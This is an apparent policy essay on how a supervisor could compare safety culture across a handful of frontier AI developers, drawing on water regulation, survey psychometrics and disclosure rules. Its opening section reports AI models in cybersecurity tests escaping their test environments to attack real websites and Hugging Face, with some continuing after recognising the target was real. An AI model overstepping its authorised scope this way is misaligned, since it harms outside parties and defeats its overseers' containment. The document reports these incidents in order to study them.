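Irregular's tests account for breaches at all four developers. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the model it had no internet access, although it did. In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, which Claude then attacked. OpenAI (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* each described an attack on a real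 website after the same kind of coincidence.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Constantin points out that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence about the models, while one badly configured test environment is a supplier management problem. A supervisor who recorded four independent containment failures would be overcounting a single mistake.

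Irregular's misconfiguration does not explain the other two incidents. In the UK institute's tests, staff deliberately gave the models internet access to make the exercise realistic, but did not tell them how they could and could not use it. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the exercise. Two involved an OpenAI model, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in the tests. The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, arose in OpenAI's own evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models exploited weaknesses in the company's research systems to reach the internet.

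The Irregular cases had one technical cause, but they still provide some evidence about each developer, because all four relied on a test environment with an open connection. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the connection until July, and that monitoring the tests in real time would have helped them find it sooner. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a broader criticism from Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others manage software vulnerabilities. She was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been watching their models in real time.

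Moussouris was commenting as an outsider, while Meta was still investigating and before Google's case was public. If she was right, however, a supervisor comparing those three companies in spring 2026 would have found no difference on this point, so none would have looked careless by comparison.

The companies' reactions are easier to compare because each made its own decisions. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. It identified the three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. Google publicly confirmed its case only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google maintained that it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies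 During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

A supervisor could ask each company who decided whether to disclose, who disagreed, and what the staff who found the problem thought of the outcome. Even these decisions were not fully independent, since OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to start looking.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. Anthropic found six problematic runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, and a company that reviewed none would have had nothing to report. The same caution applies to California's November lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth before safety. Other developers may have had far fewer incidents, or they may have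 searched less thoroughly. Before comparing the totals, a supervisor would need every company to search the same period in the same way.

Comparing one model from each company can also mislead. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini stopped before doing further damage, whereas Claude did not stop. But Anthropic's account covers three Claude models. Opus 4.7 carried on after identifying its target as real, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. The reported difference between the two developers is no larger than the difference among Anthropic's own models.

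### Why five firms may count as fewer

Firms that share contractors, staff and methods tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses. Their results then tell a supervisor less about what is normal than the same number of unrelated firms would. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If r is the average correlation between firms, the mean of n firms is only as informative as the mean of this many independent ones:

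n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation is 0 if the firms have nothing in common and 1 if common influences entirely determine their results. At a correlation of 0.5, five firms provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Nobody can estimate the correlation between AI developers from a single survey of five of them, so this example only illustrates how quickly correlation reduces the information.

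Shared influences also make firms look more alike. At the same correlation of 0.5, the spread within the group is typically about 30 per cent narrower than it would be among unrelated firms. This is harmless if the supervisor wants to know whether a firm differs from others with the same background. But a newcomer whose engineers learned their habits elsewhere could fall outside this narrow range without having a worse culture, and the supervisor might mistake the difference for a weakness.

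Frontier developers have several such links. People move between them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The developers also share evaluators. ITPro reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from the inside. METR had already been in talks with Anthropic about reviewing the Irregular incidents. It is sensible for each company to use an experienced evaluator, but if METR's methods miss some kind of fault, they may miss it at both.

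A supervisor could begin by asking every developer for a list of its outside testers, auditors and main security suppliers. If three companies rely on the same contractor to keep test environments isolated, the supervisor should examine that contractor once and treat the companies' answers on isolation as largely one answer. The supervisor can still compare how closely each company checks the contractor's work.

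These links also have advantages. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar problems within days. Companies that share suppliers and face similar risks can immediately use news of one another's failures. A supervisor may therefore want developers to exchange more information about incidents, even though this makes them less independent as points of comparison.

### Yardstick competition

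Economists have worked on a related problem for decades, because many regulated industries have few firms. A water company has no local rivals, so customers can't switch if it wastes money. If a regulator bases the company's prices on the company's own costs, the company has little reason to reduce those costs. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), Andrei Shleifer proposed instead basing each firm's price on the average costs of similar firms elsewhere.

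A firm that spends less than the others can keep the difference as profit, and a firm that spends more cannot pass the extra cost on to customers. The benchmark leaves out each firm's own costs, so a firm can't raise its price by being wasteful. The regulator's calculations make firms compete with one another even when they share no customers.

Shleifer's scheme requires that firms do not collude, and that they are similar or differ in ways the regulator can observe and correct for. Both conditions are harder to meet in a small group. Each firm contributes one-sixteenth of every other firm's benchmark when there are 17 firms, but a quarter when there are five, so two of the five that agreed to keep their costs high could noticeably weaken the pressure on the other three.

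A supervisor should be wary of applying the scheme directly to culture. Lower costs are usually better for customers, and accountants can check them, but a higher score on a staff survey is better only if staff answered honestly. If a developer's fees or freedom to release models depended on scoring as well as its competitors, managers would have a reason to tell staff how to answer.

### What regulators lose when two water companies merge

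Ofwat, the economic regulator of the water industry in England and Wales, makes comparisons of this kind, and the law protects its ability to do so. When two water companies above a certain size merge, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must consider whether the merger harms Ofwat's ability to compare companies. This is separate from the usual question of whether customers will have less choice.

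In January 2024 Pennon, the owner of South West Water, bought Sutton and East Surrey Water, which served about 750,000 people. The merger would leave Ofwat, the water regulator, with 16 water suppliers to compare instead of 17. Ofwat advised the Competition and Markets Authority that this loss would affect customers throughout England and Wales, because Ofwat uses every company's data when it decides how much the others should need to spend.

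Pennon's consultants, Oxera, estimated that losing any one of 17 companies would increase the standard error of Ofwat's cost models, a measure of their imprecision, by at most 5 per cent. The published documents give only this range. Oxera also used 24 of Ofwat's models to test the effect of losing SES, and argued that any changes in accuracy were unlikely to matter.

Ofwat replied that it had to set the right allowance for each company, not just the right average. It repeated the analysis for 15 companies and found that predictions became less precise in 50 to 60 per cent of cases (the counts in its table add up to 204 of 360, or 57 per cent). The worst-affected company would receive less precise predictions from 20 of the 24 models, and the least affected from eight. Ofwat considered the loss of precision material if a prediction range widened by more than two percentage points. It admitted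 that the ranges were already wide because it had so few companies, and said it compensated with additional analysis and by considering each company's own arguments.

In many cases, though, removing SES made the predictions more precise. SES had unusually high costs for its circumstances, so the remaining companies looked more alike. The invented survey scores show the same effect. If the firm that scored 78 left the group, the other three comparators would have scores of 74, 72 and 70, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A firm scoring 62 would then be 5.0 standard deviations below their mean, just past the new threshold of 4.97, so the supervisor would count it as unusual, although it did not count as unusual with four comparators.

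Oxera also claimed that the merger would help customers by giving Ofwat a tougher standard of efficiency. Ofwat attributed the tougher standard to a "formula effect". Oxera had set the standard at the upper quartile, the level that separates the most efficient quarter of companies from the rest. This is the efficiency of the fifth-best company when there are 17, but it lies between the fourth and the fifth when there are 16. The standard therefore rose without any company becoming more efficient. A supervisor who used quartiles for a handful of AI developers would see much larger jumps when the number of developers changed.

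SES was also valuable for its service, which was not visible in its costs. Ofwat described it as a high performer in many areas, which had helped to set demanding targets for the whole industry. *Our response to CMA’s consultation*, by the water consumer body CCW, gives the example of leakage, on which SES did well and South West Water was below average. Similarly, an AI developer with a poor overall score might have the best system for reporting dangerous faults. If that developer dropped out of the comparison, the supervisor would lose that example.

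The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) found a realistic prospect that the merger would harm Ofwat's comparisons. Pennon had already accepted in April that there was enough evidence for this. To avoid a longer investigation, the companies offered commitments, which the CMA said in mid-May it might accept. CCW supported a proposal that the merged company keep separate cost and performance information for SES. Separate information preserves some of the data, but the two businesses have one owner and will probably become more alike, so Ofwat will gradually lose the independent comparison.

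Ofwat and Pennon both had an interest in the answer, and the published documents leave out most of the sums of money, so outsiders can't tell how much a lost comparator costs customers. The case does show that a regulator of 17 companies considered the loss of one serious enough to oppose the merger as it stood.

The loss would be much greater for a supervisor of five AI developers. The threshold for judging one firm against the others rises only from 2.20 to 2.22 standard deviations when a group shrinks from 17 firms to 16, but from 3.56 to 4.97 when it shrinks from five to four.

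In an earlier case, Pennon's purchase of Bristol Water, the CMA listed questions that would suit a merger between AI developers. It asked how many independent observations would remain, how good they would be, whether the lost company resembled the others or differed from them in important ways, and whether the regulator could change its methods to compensate. A government that wanted to supervise AI developers by comparing them could require the same assessment before two of them merged. It could also approve the merger on condition that the two laboratories' staff were surveyed separately.

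## Yardsticks other than peer firms

A supervisor with only four other firms to compare each AI developer with can also compare the developer with its own past, its published promises, a stated expectation, or firms in another hazardous industry, and can compare its teams with one another. Financial supervisors already use several of these methods alongside peer comparison, but using them to make up for a shortage of peers among AI developers is only a proposal.

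### A firm's own earlier results

A supervisor can survey a developer every year to learn whether the developer's culture is improving, even without knowing what is normal for the industry. Fewer things change at one firm between surveys than differ between firms, as with DNB's repeated visits to one bank. The supervisor should use the same wording, survey the same kinds of staff and do so at the same time of year, because people may answer differently in the week before a major release than in a quiet month.

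Fast hiring can make survey results improve even when the culture hasn't. Suppose 400 people at a developer answered last year, and 62 per cent said they would report their own mistake the same day. This year 600 people answer, and the share is 71 per cent. But half of them are new, and 79 per cent of the newcomers agreed, compared with 63 per cent of the existing staff. The existing staff's answers have hardly changed, and the newcomers may not yet have seen what happens to people who report their mistakes. A supervisor can detect this by recording how long respondents have worked at the firm, as APRA did in its pilot. Departures are harder to correct for, because the most frustrated employees may be the ones who left.

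Scores can also rise because managers tell staff how to answer. For *Safety sans frontières*, Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015) surveyed air traffic organisations in 17 European countries. They did not name the countries, partly because they feared that a poor score would bring public pressure and that organisations would respond by hiding problems or encouraging favourable answers.

This kind of coaching becomes apparent when survey answers improve but behaviour does not. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot study of cybersecurity culture in one industrial organisation, recommends checking survey answers against simulated phishing emails. At an AI developer, the supervisor could agree with one or two executives to plant a harmless fault in a test log, then time how long somebody takes to report it.

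A developer can improve every year and still be careless. Irish bank executives overlooked the same possibility at their own banks when they measured their progress from the worst point of the financial crisis.

### Teams within a firm

A developer with few peers may have dozens of teams to compare. If 80 per cent of the people in seven teams say they can question a release date, but only 45 per cent in the eighth do, the supervisor knows which team to look at next. All eight teams work under the same executives, pay system and laws, so none of these easily explains the gap.

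In the cybersecurity pilot, survey answers were positive overall but varied with people's roles and with the organisation's policies in each country. The researchers needed interviews to interpret these differences, which revealed, for example, concerns about outside workers' access. A supervisor should likewise treat a team's low score as a reason for interviews, because in a team of 12, one person's answer moves the result by about eight percentage points.

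The supervisor can also compare teams that do the same work at different developers, such as those that test models for dangerous abilities. APRA did this with underwriters.

Comparing teams adds only limited information about the industry, however, because teams at the same firm share leaders and habits. The formula for correlated firms in the previous section also applies to teams. If there are eight teams at each of five developers, and the correlation between teams at the same firm is 0.5, the 40 teams provide about as much information on the industry as nine independent ones. Even with an unlimited number of teams at these five developers, the figure could not exceed ten.

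Comparing teams also fails when the problem comes from the firm's leadership. If the chief executive punishes bad news, people may keep quiet in every team, so no team will stand out. The supervisor should suspect this if results are uniform but the firm's records show faults that several teams knew about and nobody raised.

### Leaders and staff

The air traffic survey shows how much managers and staff can disagree. Reader and colleagues received usable answers from 5,176 operational staff, mostly people who control or directly support air traffic, and 1,230 managers. One group of questions covered incident reporting, including whether people who report incidents are treated fairly. Higher scores are better.

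| Region of Europe | Operational staff | Managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 4.08 | 4.17 | 0.09 |
| Western | 3.23 | 3.42 | 0.19 |
| Eastern | 3.00 | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| Southern | 2.26 | 3.55 | 1.29 |

Southern Europe would have ranked second of the four regions on managers' answers alone, but its operational staff's answers put it last by a wide margin. A supervisor who relied on executives' accounts of an AI developer could likewise overrate its safety culture.

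The supervisor needs to specify which leaders a question is about. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* describes a questionnaire that Siegl, Clarke and colleagues developed for Britain's nuclear regulator. When they tried out early versions, workers kept saying that their answers depended on the level of leadership, so the researchers asked about senior leaders and line managers separately. Line managers averaged 4.28 out of 5 on whether their behaviour matched their safety messages, and senior leaders averaged 3.59, a difference that a single question about "management" would have hidden.

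A small gap between executives' and engineers' scores may mean that reporting works well, or that everyone has accepted that it is pointless. Low scores from both groups, or very few reports in a year of hectic testing, suggest the second. Managers may also understand the questions differently from staff. *Psychometric properties of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture* (Hammer, Ernstmann and colleagues, 2011) therefore tested the managers' version of a hospital survey separately, on 551 German medical directors.

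### A developer's published commitments

A supervisor can judge a developer against its own published promises, which the developer cannot easily call unreasonable because it wrote them. For each promise, the supervisor can write down what evidence would show that the developer kept it, and then trace actual cases to look for that evidence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published safety plans, rather than their conduct, against fixed criteria. It gives xAI 75 per cent for speak-up culture because the company's plan promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It gives xAI 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because the plan mentions employee surveys. But the quoted passage is about asking staff to predict advances in AI, which would reveal little about how they handle risk. To judge xAI's conduct, a supervisor would have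 to find out whether anyone had used the anonymous channel and how the company treated employees who raised concerns openly.

Judging firms by whether they keep their own commitments favours those that promise little. A firm that promises to answer safety reports within two days and takes five has broken its word, while one that promises only to "take reports seriously" has not, even if it takes a month. The supervisor should therefore use commitments to judge whether a firm is reliable, not to rank firms by how many promises they break. A spotless record alongside vague promises is a warning sign, as is a promise that a firm drops from the next version of its plan soon after missing it. The supervisor will notice the change only if it has kept dated copies.

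### Fixed supervisory expectations

Federal Reserve staff must now assess banks against supervisory expectations instead of the best practice among their peers. A standard of this kind can expose failings that every AI developer shares.

Expectations about conduct are easier to defend than a required survey score. Reader and colleagues noted that their industry would still have to decide which scores were good or poor before using them to measure performance. Siegl and colleagues are more concrete and describe healthy and unhealthy habits in each area. In an unhealthy nuclear organisation, for instance, people who raise concerns receive no feedback. A supervisor of AI developers could therefore expect them to give anyone who reports a dangerous fault a reasoned answer within 14 days.

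A contributor to Starling Insights' collection says the most important indicator of a firm's culture is how it reacts when things go wrong, and would look especially at how it treats its most successful people. The supervisor could therefore also expect an inquiry into an incident to cover the decisions of senior staff.

Firms can meet an expectation in form only. A manager could send everyone who reports a concern an automatic message on the first day and do nothing else. The supervisor would then see perfect records while staff still said reporting was useless. Even in the heavily regulated British nuclear industry, workers gave an average of 4.17 for understanding and following safety rules but only 3.44 for confidence that somebody would act on their concerns. An expectation may also be too easy. If every developer meets it immediately and serious faults still go unreported, the supervisor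 should revise it.

### Scores from other hazardous industries

With so few AI developers, a supervisor may want to compare them with nuclear plants, airlines or hospitals, where researchers have surveyed safety culture for decades. *Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* compares two fields in this way, using 23 similar questions asked at 15 hospitals and in 226 naval aviation squadrons. Answers that suggested a lack of concern for safety made up 17.5 per cent of those from hospital staff and 5.6 per cent of those from naval aviators. In hazardous hospital areas such as emergency departments, the share was 20.9 per cent.

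A gap this large probably reflects a real difference, and hospitals could see from it that much better results were possible somewhere. But pilots and nurses do different work, and military staff may answer questions about their superiors differently from civilians. A supervisor needs evidence that the questions measure the same thing in both places, which statisticians call measurement invariance, before it treats a smaller gap as a difference in culture.

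### When the same question measures something different

One statement in the air traffic questionnaire is: "We get timely feedback on the safety issues we raise." An air traffic controller might take "safety issues" to mean two aircraft coming too close. At an AI developer, one engineer might think of a model that helped with a cyberattack, and another of a chatbot that insulted a customer. "Timely" could mean before the next shift or before the next release. Two organisations that handle reports equally well could therefore get different scores.

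A simple equation shows what can go wrong. Leaving chance aside, suppose the average answer to a question is

answer = a + b × c

Here c is the quality of the culture, b is how strongly the answer depends on it, and a is a starting level that reflects how people read the question and use the scale. Xu, Payne and Bergman (2018), in *The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines*, distinguish three conditions, each stricter than the one before:

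- Configural invariance means that the questions fall into the same topics in both groups.
- Metric invariance means that b is also the same, so an improvement in culture changes the answers by the same amount.
- Scalar invariance means that a is the same too, so people in equally good cultures give the same answers.

A supervisor can compare averages only if all three hold. Suppose culture is equally good at a power plant and an AI developer, with c at 3 and b at 0.8 in both. If a is 1.4 at the plant and 0.8 at the developer, the plant scores 3.8 and the developer 3.2, and the whole gap comes from the way people answer.

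The equation also shows why a firm's own history is useful. If *a* stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when the supervisor subtracts last year's score from this year's, so the supervisor does not need to know its value.

### What researchers found when they tested this

Xu and colleagues tested a safety questionnaire on 8,790 employees of one chemical company, at 76 sites in 19 countries. They grouped the employees by language, rank, type of contract, working environment and national culture. They concluded that the questionnaire can measure different things in different groups, and that when it does, nobody should compare the groups' scores or combine them into a score for a site. Since this can happen within one company, a supervisor cannot assume that the questionnaire measures the same thing at two companies.

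The air traffic results are more encouraging but still incomplete. Reader and colleagues divided respondents into eight groups (operational staff and managers in each of four regions) and tested increasingly strict versions of the same statistical model. They measured fit on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.90 or higher is good.

| What the model assumed to be equal in all eight groups | Fit |
|---|---|
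| The topics that the questions form | 0.918 |
| Also how strongly answers depend on those topics | 0.899 |
| Also the starting levels of the answers | 0.747 |

The researchers treated a fall in fit of more than about 0.01 between steps as a sign that an assumption had failed. The first two assumptions held reasonably well, but the third clearly failed. When they assumed equal starting levels only among managers, the fit recovered to 0.884, so most of the misfit came from operational staff.

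Reader and colleagues took this as a sign that safety culture itself might differ between regions. They may be right, but their model could not cleanly separate real differences in culture from differences in how people answered, so the regional scores for incident reporting should be treated with some caution. The researchers planned to study whether countries can be benchmarked against each other. Noort, Reader and colleagues later surveyed 13,616 air traffic employees in 21 countries for *The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (2016), and found lower scores in countries whose people are less comfortable with uncertainty.

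Other researchers tested parts of the requirement:

- *Professional subcultures in nuclear power plants* found six topics in the answers from one Swedish plant, and the same six fitted acceptably at two others. This supports configural invariance.
- *Incorporating work experience of medical staff into patient safety climate management* compared 717 more experienced medical staff with 595 less experienced ones. After the researchers dropped five of 29 questions, the answers met the metric condition. They went on to compare how topics influenced one another, which does not require equal starting levels.
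- Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, analysed 50,513 answers from 331 American hospitals. The 12 topics held up, with a few exceptions, for individuals, hospital units and whole hospitals. This makes it reasonable to speak of a hospital's score, but it does not prove that every hospital's staff read the questions alike.

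All of these researchers worked within a single industry, usually with questions written for that industry. Wray and Martinez-Corcoles, in *Assessing safety culture in the energy industry*, adapted a nuclear questionnaire for energy companies in general and had to remove two questions after trying it on 146 employees. AI development differs from nuclear power much more than an ordinary power company does.

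### What to borrow from the nuclear industry

The British nuclear questionnaire is a good model for building a survey. Siegl and colleagues began with interviews and a review of earlier surveys, then asked 14 people to think aloud as they answered, which led them to change "front-line workers" to "workers". They surveyed 952 people and then 3,480, and by the end had cut the questionnaire from 90 questions to 60. Fifteen of Britain's 17 nuclear licence holders took part in the larger survey.

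As an outside check on the scores, 67 inspectors rated the safety performance of the 15 organisations. Those with high ratings scored significantly better on all six areas of the questionnaire. The difference was less clear at the upper end, where organisations with high and medium ratings differed on only three areas. Inspectors may also have based their ratings partly on the same visible habits that staff described, so the two measures were not fully independent.

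A supervisor could try the same check on five developers by comparing their ranking on the survey with experienced inspectors' ranking of them. By chance, the two rankings would match perfectly once in 120 times, and with at most one pair of neighbours swapped about once in 24 times. A looser match would be weak evidence that the survey works.

Shaw (2023), an inspector at the nuclear regulator, says in *Development of a safety culture model and measure* that the regulator is willing to let other hazardous industries use the safety culture questionnaire for non-commercial purposes, but warns that it may measure inaccurately in a new setting unless academics test it there. A supervisor of AI developers could therefore borrow its topics and adapt its questions, but should not treat the nuclear average of 4.40 for willingness to challenge unsafe behaviour as a target.

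Testing across AI developers looks feasible because the smallest of the eight air traffic groups had only 97 people, and a developer will usually have more relevant staff than that. The supervisor can also leave less room for interpretation by asking about events, such as "Did you receive an answer to your last safety report within 14 days?", instead of asking whether feedback is timely.

### Pooling evidence among national authorities

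The shortage of peers is even more severe in European air traffic control than in AI, because each country has its own provider and a national authority may have no other domestic provider to compare it with. EUROCONTROL, which manages the European air traffic network, started a joint programme to measure safety culture in 2006. LSE's *Measuring and improving safety culture in the aviation industry* explains that the programme followed fatal collisions at Milan in 2001 and over Überlingen in 2002. Over six years, 27 providers took part, using a common questionnaire that allowed a comparison no country could have made alone.

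AI supervisors would gain less from pooling. Each air traffic provider that joined the European programme added a different organisation to the comparison, but if American, British and European authorities each surveyed OpenAI, they would have three sets of answers about one company. Pooling would give supervisors more experience and better access, but it would add new developers only where a supervisor cannot interview their staff and a foreign authority can.

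Experience may be the greater benefit. An authority new to supervising AI could borrow an assessor who has examined dozens of organisations, as the Central Bank of Ireland did when it worked with DNB. An assessor from a nuclear or aviation regulator would recognise evasive answers and a frightened workforce. But the assessor might expect the formal procedures of a power station and mistake an informal research group for a careless one. Pairing the assessor with someone who has worked in an AI laboratory would help.

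The authorities would need to agree on questions, translations and what counts as evidence. Several supervisors in the Starling Insights collection want such a "shared grammar" more than identical national standards. Even the European air traffic researchers had to revise many questions before they had a consistent model, and *Development of a methodology for understanding and enhancing safety culture* acknowledges that their early work only partly achieved its aim.

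Pooled results can mislead if authorities judge the same evidence differently. The supervisor should suspect this when developers' results depend on which authority examined them. To check, assessors from two authorities could read the same interview notes separately and compare their conclusions before discussing them.

### An assessment plan for one developer

In the earlier example, a developer's survey score rose from 62 to 71 per cent. The supervisor wants to know whether people who report a dangerous fault in a model get a proper hearing, so it combines the earlier survey results, the gap between leaders and staff, and the company's published promise to answer every such report within 14 days. The figures are invented.

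Before collecting anything, the supervisor writes down what would worry it:

- no improvement among longer-serving staff
- a gap of more than 20 percentage points between executives and staff
- late answers to more than one report in ten

Five employees first test the survey questions, thinking aloud as they answer. Two examiners then run the survey and interview 15 people. A third, who has not seen the survey results, reads all 40 fault reports from the past year.

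| Yardstick | Result |
|---|---|
| Earlier results | 71% would report their own mistake the same day, up from 62% |
| Leaders and staff | 18 of 20 executives say reports get an answer in time; 55% of staff agree |
| Published commitment | 24 of the 40 reports received an answer within 14 days |

The first result looks good and the other two look bad. The supervisor should first check each result for its usual fault, and it should not average the three into a verdict of "fair", because they concern different things and one may be misleading. Here the survey score rose because of newcomers and barely changed among longer-serving staff. According to the files, 60 per cent of reports received a timely answer, which is close to what staff said and far from what the executives believed.

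The supervisor can conclude that the company often breaks its promise, that its executives do not know this, and that there is no good evidence of improvement. These findings do not show whether the company is worse than other developers, but the supervisor does not need to know that before asking for a change.

Other disagreements call for different conclusions. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* compared survey answers with interviews and observed practices in several countries and found that they sometimes conflicted, so a supervisor should expect this to happen:

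- If the company answers reports on time but staff still distrust the process, the supervisor should read the answers. They may be prompt and empty, or staff may remember how managers treated somebody two years ago.
- If leaders and staff both describe the process as good but the files show late answers, people may have stopped taking the promise seriously, or 14 days may be too short for a difficult fault. The supervisor should examine the late cases before deciding which.
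- If all three results are good but an incident reveals a fault that several people had noticed and not reported, the supervisor should withdraw its favourable conclusion. The files contain only the reports that people chose to make.

Records usually give better evidence of what happened, and interviews usually give better evidence of why. If further checks don't settle a disagreement, the supervisor should describe the culture as uncertain, ask the company to correct any failure the records clearly show, and repeat the disputed measurement within a few months.

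## Reporting findings when each firm can be recognised

A supervisor that has examined five developers must decide who may read the findings. Even if the findings leave out names, readers may be able to work out which firm or person each one concerns, a problem called identifiability. Leaving out names protects one bank among sixty fairly well, but it protects one AI developer among five much less, because competitors, journalists and former employees already know a good deal about all five.

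### How readers recognise a firm

Readers can sometimes identify a firm by ruling out the others. Suppose a supervisor reports that one of five developers has no anonymous channel for safety concerns. If the other four describe such a channel on their websites, anyone can name the fifth. A developer that readers wrongly suspect also has good reason to tell journalists that the finding concerns another firm, and once four developers have truthfully done so, readers can identify the fifth.

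Readers can identify the firms in an anonymous finding if it covers every firm in a known group. In 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the results of its examinations of credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. It didn't name any agency, but it wrote that all the large ones had kept inadequate records of their rating decisions (Carrier Management, 2013). The large agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so the SEC had in effect named all three. Such a finding does relatively little harm, since none of the three looks worse than the other two.

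A single detail, such as an unusual job title or the name of a committee, can identify a developer. If only one developer postponed a release in March, a supervisor who mentions the postponement has revealed which developer is meant. Details that don't identify a developer separately can also do so together. Two of the five developers may be divisions of larger companies, and two may release their models openly, but perhaps only one fits both descriptions.

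Finally, somebody may leak the findings. A supervisor's private letter to a developer will reach its directors, executives and lawyers, and probably the managers who have to respond. If 20 people at each of the five developers read their letter, 100 people could leak something. A leak exposes only one developer if each letter covers only its recipient, but it exposes the whole group if each letter includes a ranking of all five.

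### What an average gives away

An average can reveal one firm's score, because the other firms that contributed to it know their own scores and can subtract them. Suppose three firms have an average score of 62, so their scores add up to 186. If two of them scored 70 and 64 and tell each other, they can work out that the third scored 186 − 134 = 52.

If the supervisor also publishes the standard deviation, which is 9.17 points here, one firm can work out almost as much alone. The firm that scored 70 knows that the other two average 58, so their scores must be 58 + d and 58 − d. Only d = 6 gives the published standard deviation, so the scores are 64 and 52, though the firm still has to guess which competitor got which.

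Five firms are safer. Suppose they score 70, 66, 64, 58 and 52, which also gives an average of 62.

| Firms that share their scores | What they can work out |
|---|---|
| The firm on 70, alone | the other four average 60 |
| The firms on 70 and 64 | the other three average about 59 |
| The firms on 70, 66 and 64 | the other two average 55 |
| All except the lowest | the fifth scored 52 |

A single developer learns little about the others from the average of five developers' scores. Four developers are unlikely to share their scores to expose the fifth, but each may announce a good result to customers or job applicants, and then anyone can calculate the fifth score from the average. A supervisor can reduce this risk by requiring firms to agree beforehand not to publicise their scores.

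Rounding helps too. If the supervisor rounds the average of the three firms to the nearest whole number, the two that pool their scores can place the third only between 50.5 and 53.5. If the supervisor rounds to the nearest ten, the range widens to 31 to 61. That coarser figure still gives readers a rough idea of the group's level, but it would hide most year-to-year changes.

### Four of five Irish lenders

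On 4 October 2018, officials of the Central Bank of Ireland gave evidence to a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. They discussed the culture review of the five banks and the repayments, known as redress, to customers affected by the tracker mortgage scandal. The exchange that follows concerned only redress.

The transcript, the Oireachtas' *Behaviour and Culture of the Irish Retail Banks Report*, shows how the officials gradually revealed information. The governor, Philip Lane, said that four of the five main lenders were close to finishing. When a member asked which one was behind, Lane's colleague Rowland said she could not name it. She also declined to say how many of the roughly 3,000 customers still waiting were at each of the five banks. Asked for the same figures without names, she said she did not have them. Lane then said that one bank accounted for most of the remaining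 cases. A member recalled that officials had earlier told the committee about computer problems delaying payments at one particular bank.

The officials did not confirm that this was the lender that had fallen behind, and nothing else in the exchange did. Lane had said earlier in the hearing that computer systems were holding up "some of these banks", so more than one may have been delayed. But listeners could now link a named bank to the delay. If they were wrong, they would blame a bank that had nearly finished, and the officials could not clear it without making the right one easier to identify.

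At the start of the hearing, the chairman reminded witnesses not to criticise any person or organisation by name "or in such a way as to make him, her or it identifiable". The officials followed this more closely when they discussed culture. Lane told the committee they could not discuss the issues at individual banks, and neither he nor Rowland said how many banks had a given problem.

A supervisor of AI developers should expect similar questions from legislators. Its officials could agree beforehand on what they will say and refuse to add to it, even when another detail seems harmless. They would also need a list of everything the supervisor has said publicly about each developer, because someone may combine today's answer with one from last year.

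### Testing protective rules on five developers

Organisations that publish statistics about people or firms use several rules to make it harder to recognise any one of them. Most work best with large groups, so a supervisor should try them on its own group before relying on them. The figures for developers are invented.

A minimum group size is the simplest rule. The supervisor might publish a figure only if at least three firms contributed to it. An average for all five developers meets this rule, but publishing a second average can undo the protection. If the average is 62 for all five and 66 for three independent laboratories, the remaining two must average 56, and either of them can subtract its own score from their total of 112 to find the other's.

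When a firm joins a group, the change in the average can also reveal its score. In the AI Safety Index of summer 2026, which names companies, the average score is 1.39 without Mistral and 1.27 with it. From those rounded averages, a reader would estimate Mistral's score at about 0.31, close to the published 0.33, so the averages would have revealed it even if the index had been anonymous. A supervisor with five developers could publish no figures for groups smaller than five, but it would then have to stop publishing averages if one developer left.

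Another rule limits how much one firm may contribute to a total. Suppose five developers received 340, 25, 15, 12 and 8 safety reports from their staff last year, and the supervisor publishes the total of 400. The developer with 25 can subtract its own reports and conclude that the largest figure is at most 375, which is about 10 per cent too high. The supervisor could instead average the share of reports that each developer answered on time, giving each developer a fifth of the weight however many reports it received.

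A table with one row for each person or firm is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others on all the characteristics that readers might already know. Suppose the supervisor publishes a table of five unnamed developers, listing two as independent laboratories and three as divisions of larger companies. This table is k-anonymous for k = 2. If the supervisor adds a column on open release, and only one division releases its models openly, the table no longer meets the standard because that division's row matches no other.

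With k = 3, the supervisor could not divide the five developers into groups, because one group would have two members or fewer. Only k = 2 allows a division, and it gives weak protection. In a group of two, each developer will recognise its own row and therefore know which row belongs to the other. If both rows record that managers punished people for raising concerns, readers learn this about both developers without knowing which row is whose.

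### The former antitrust safe harbour

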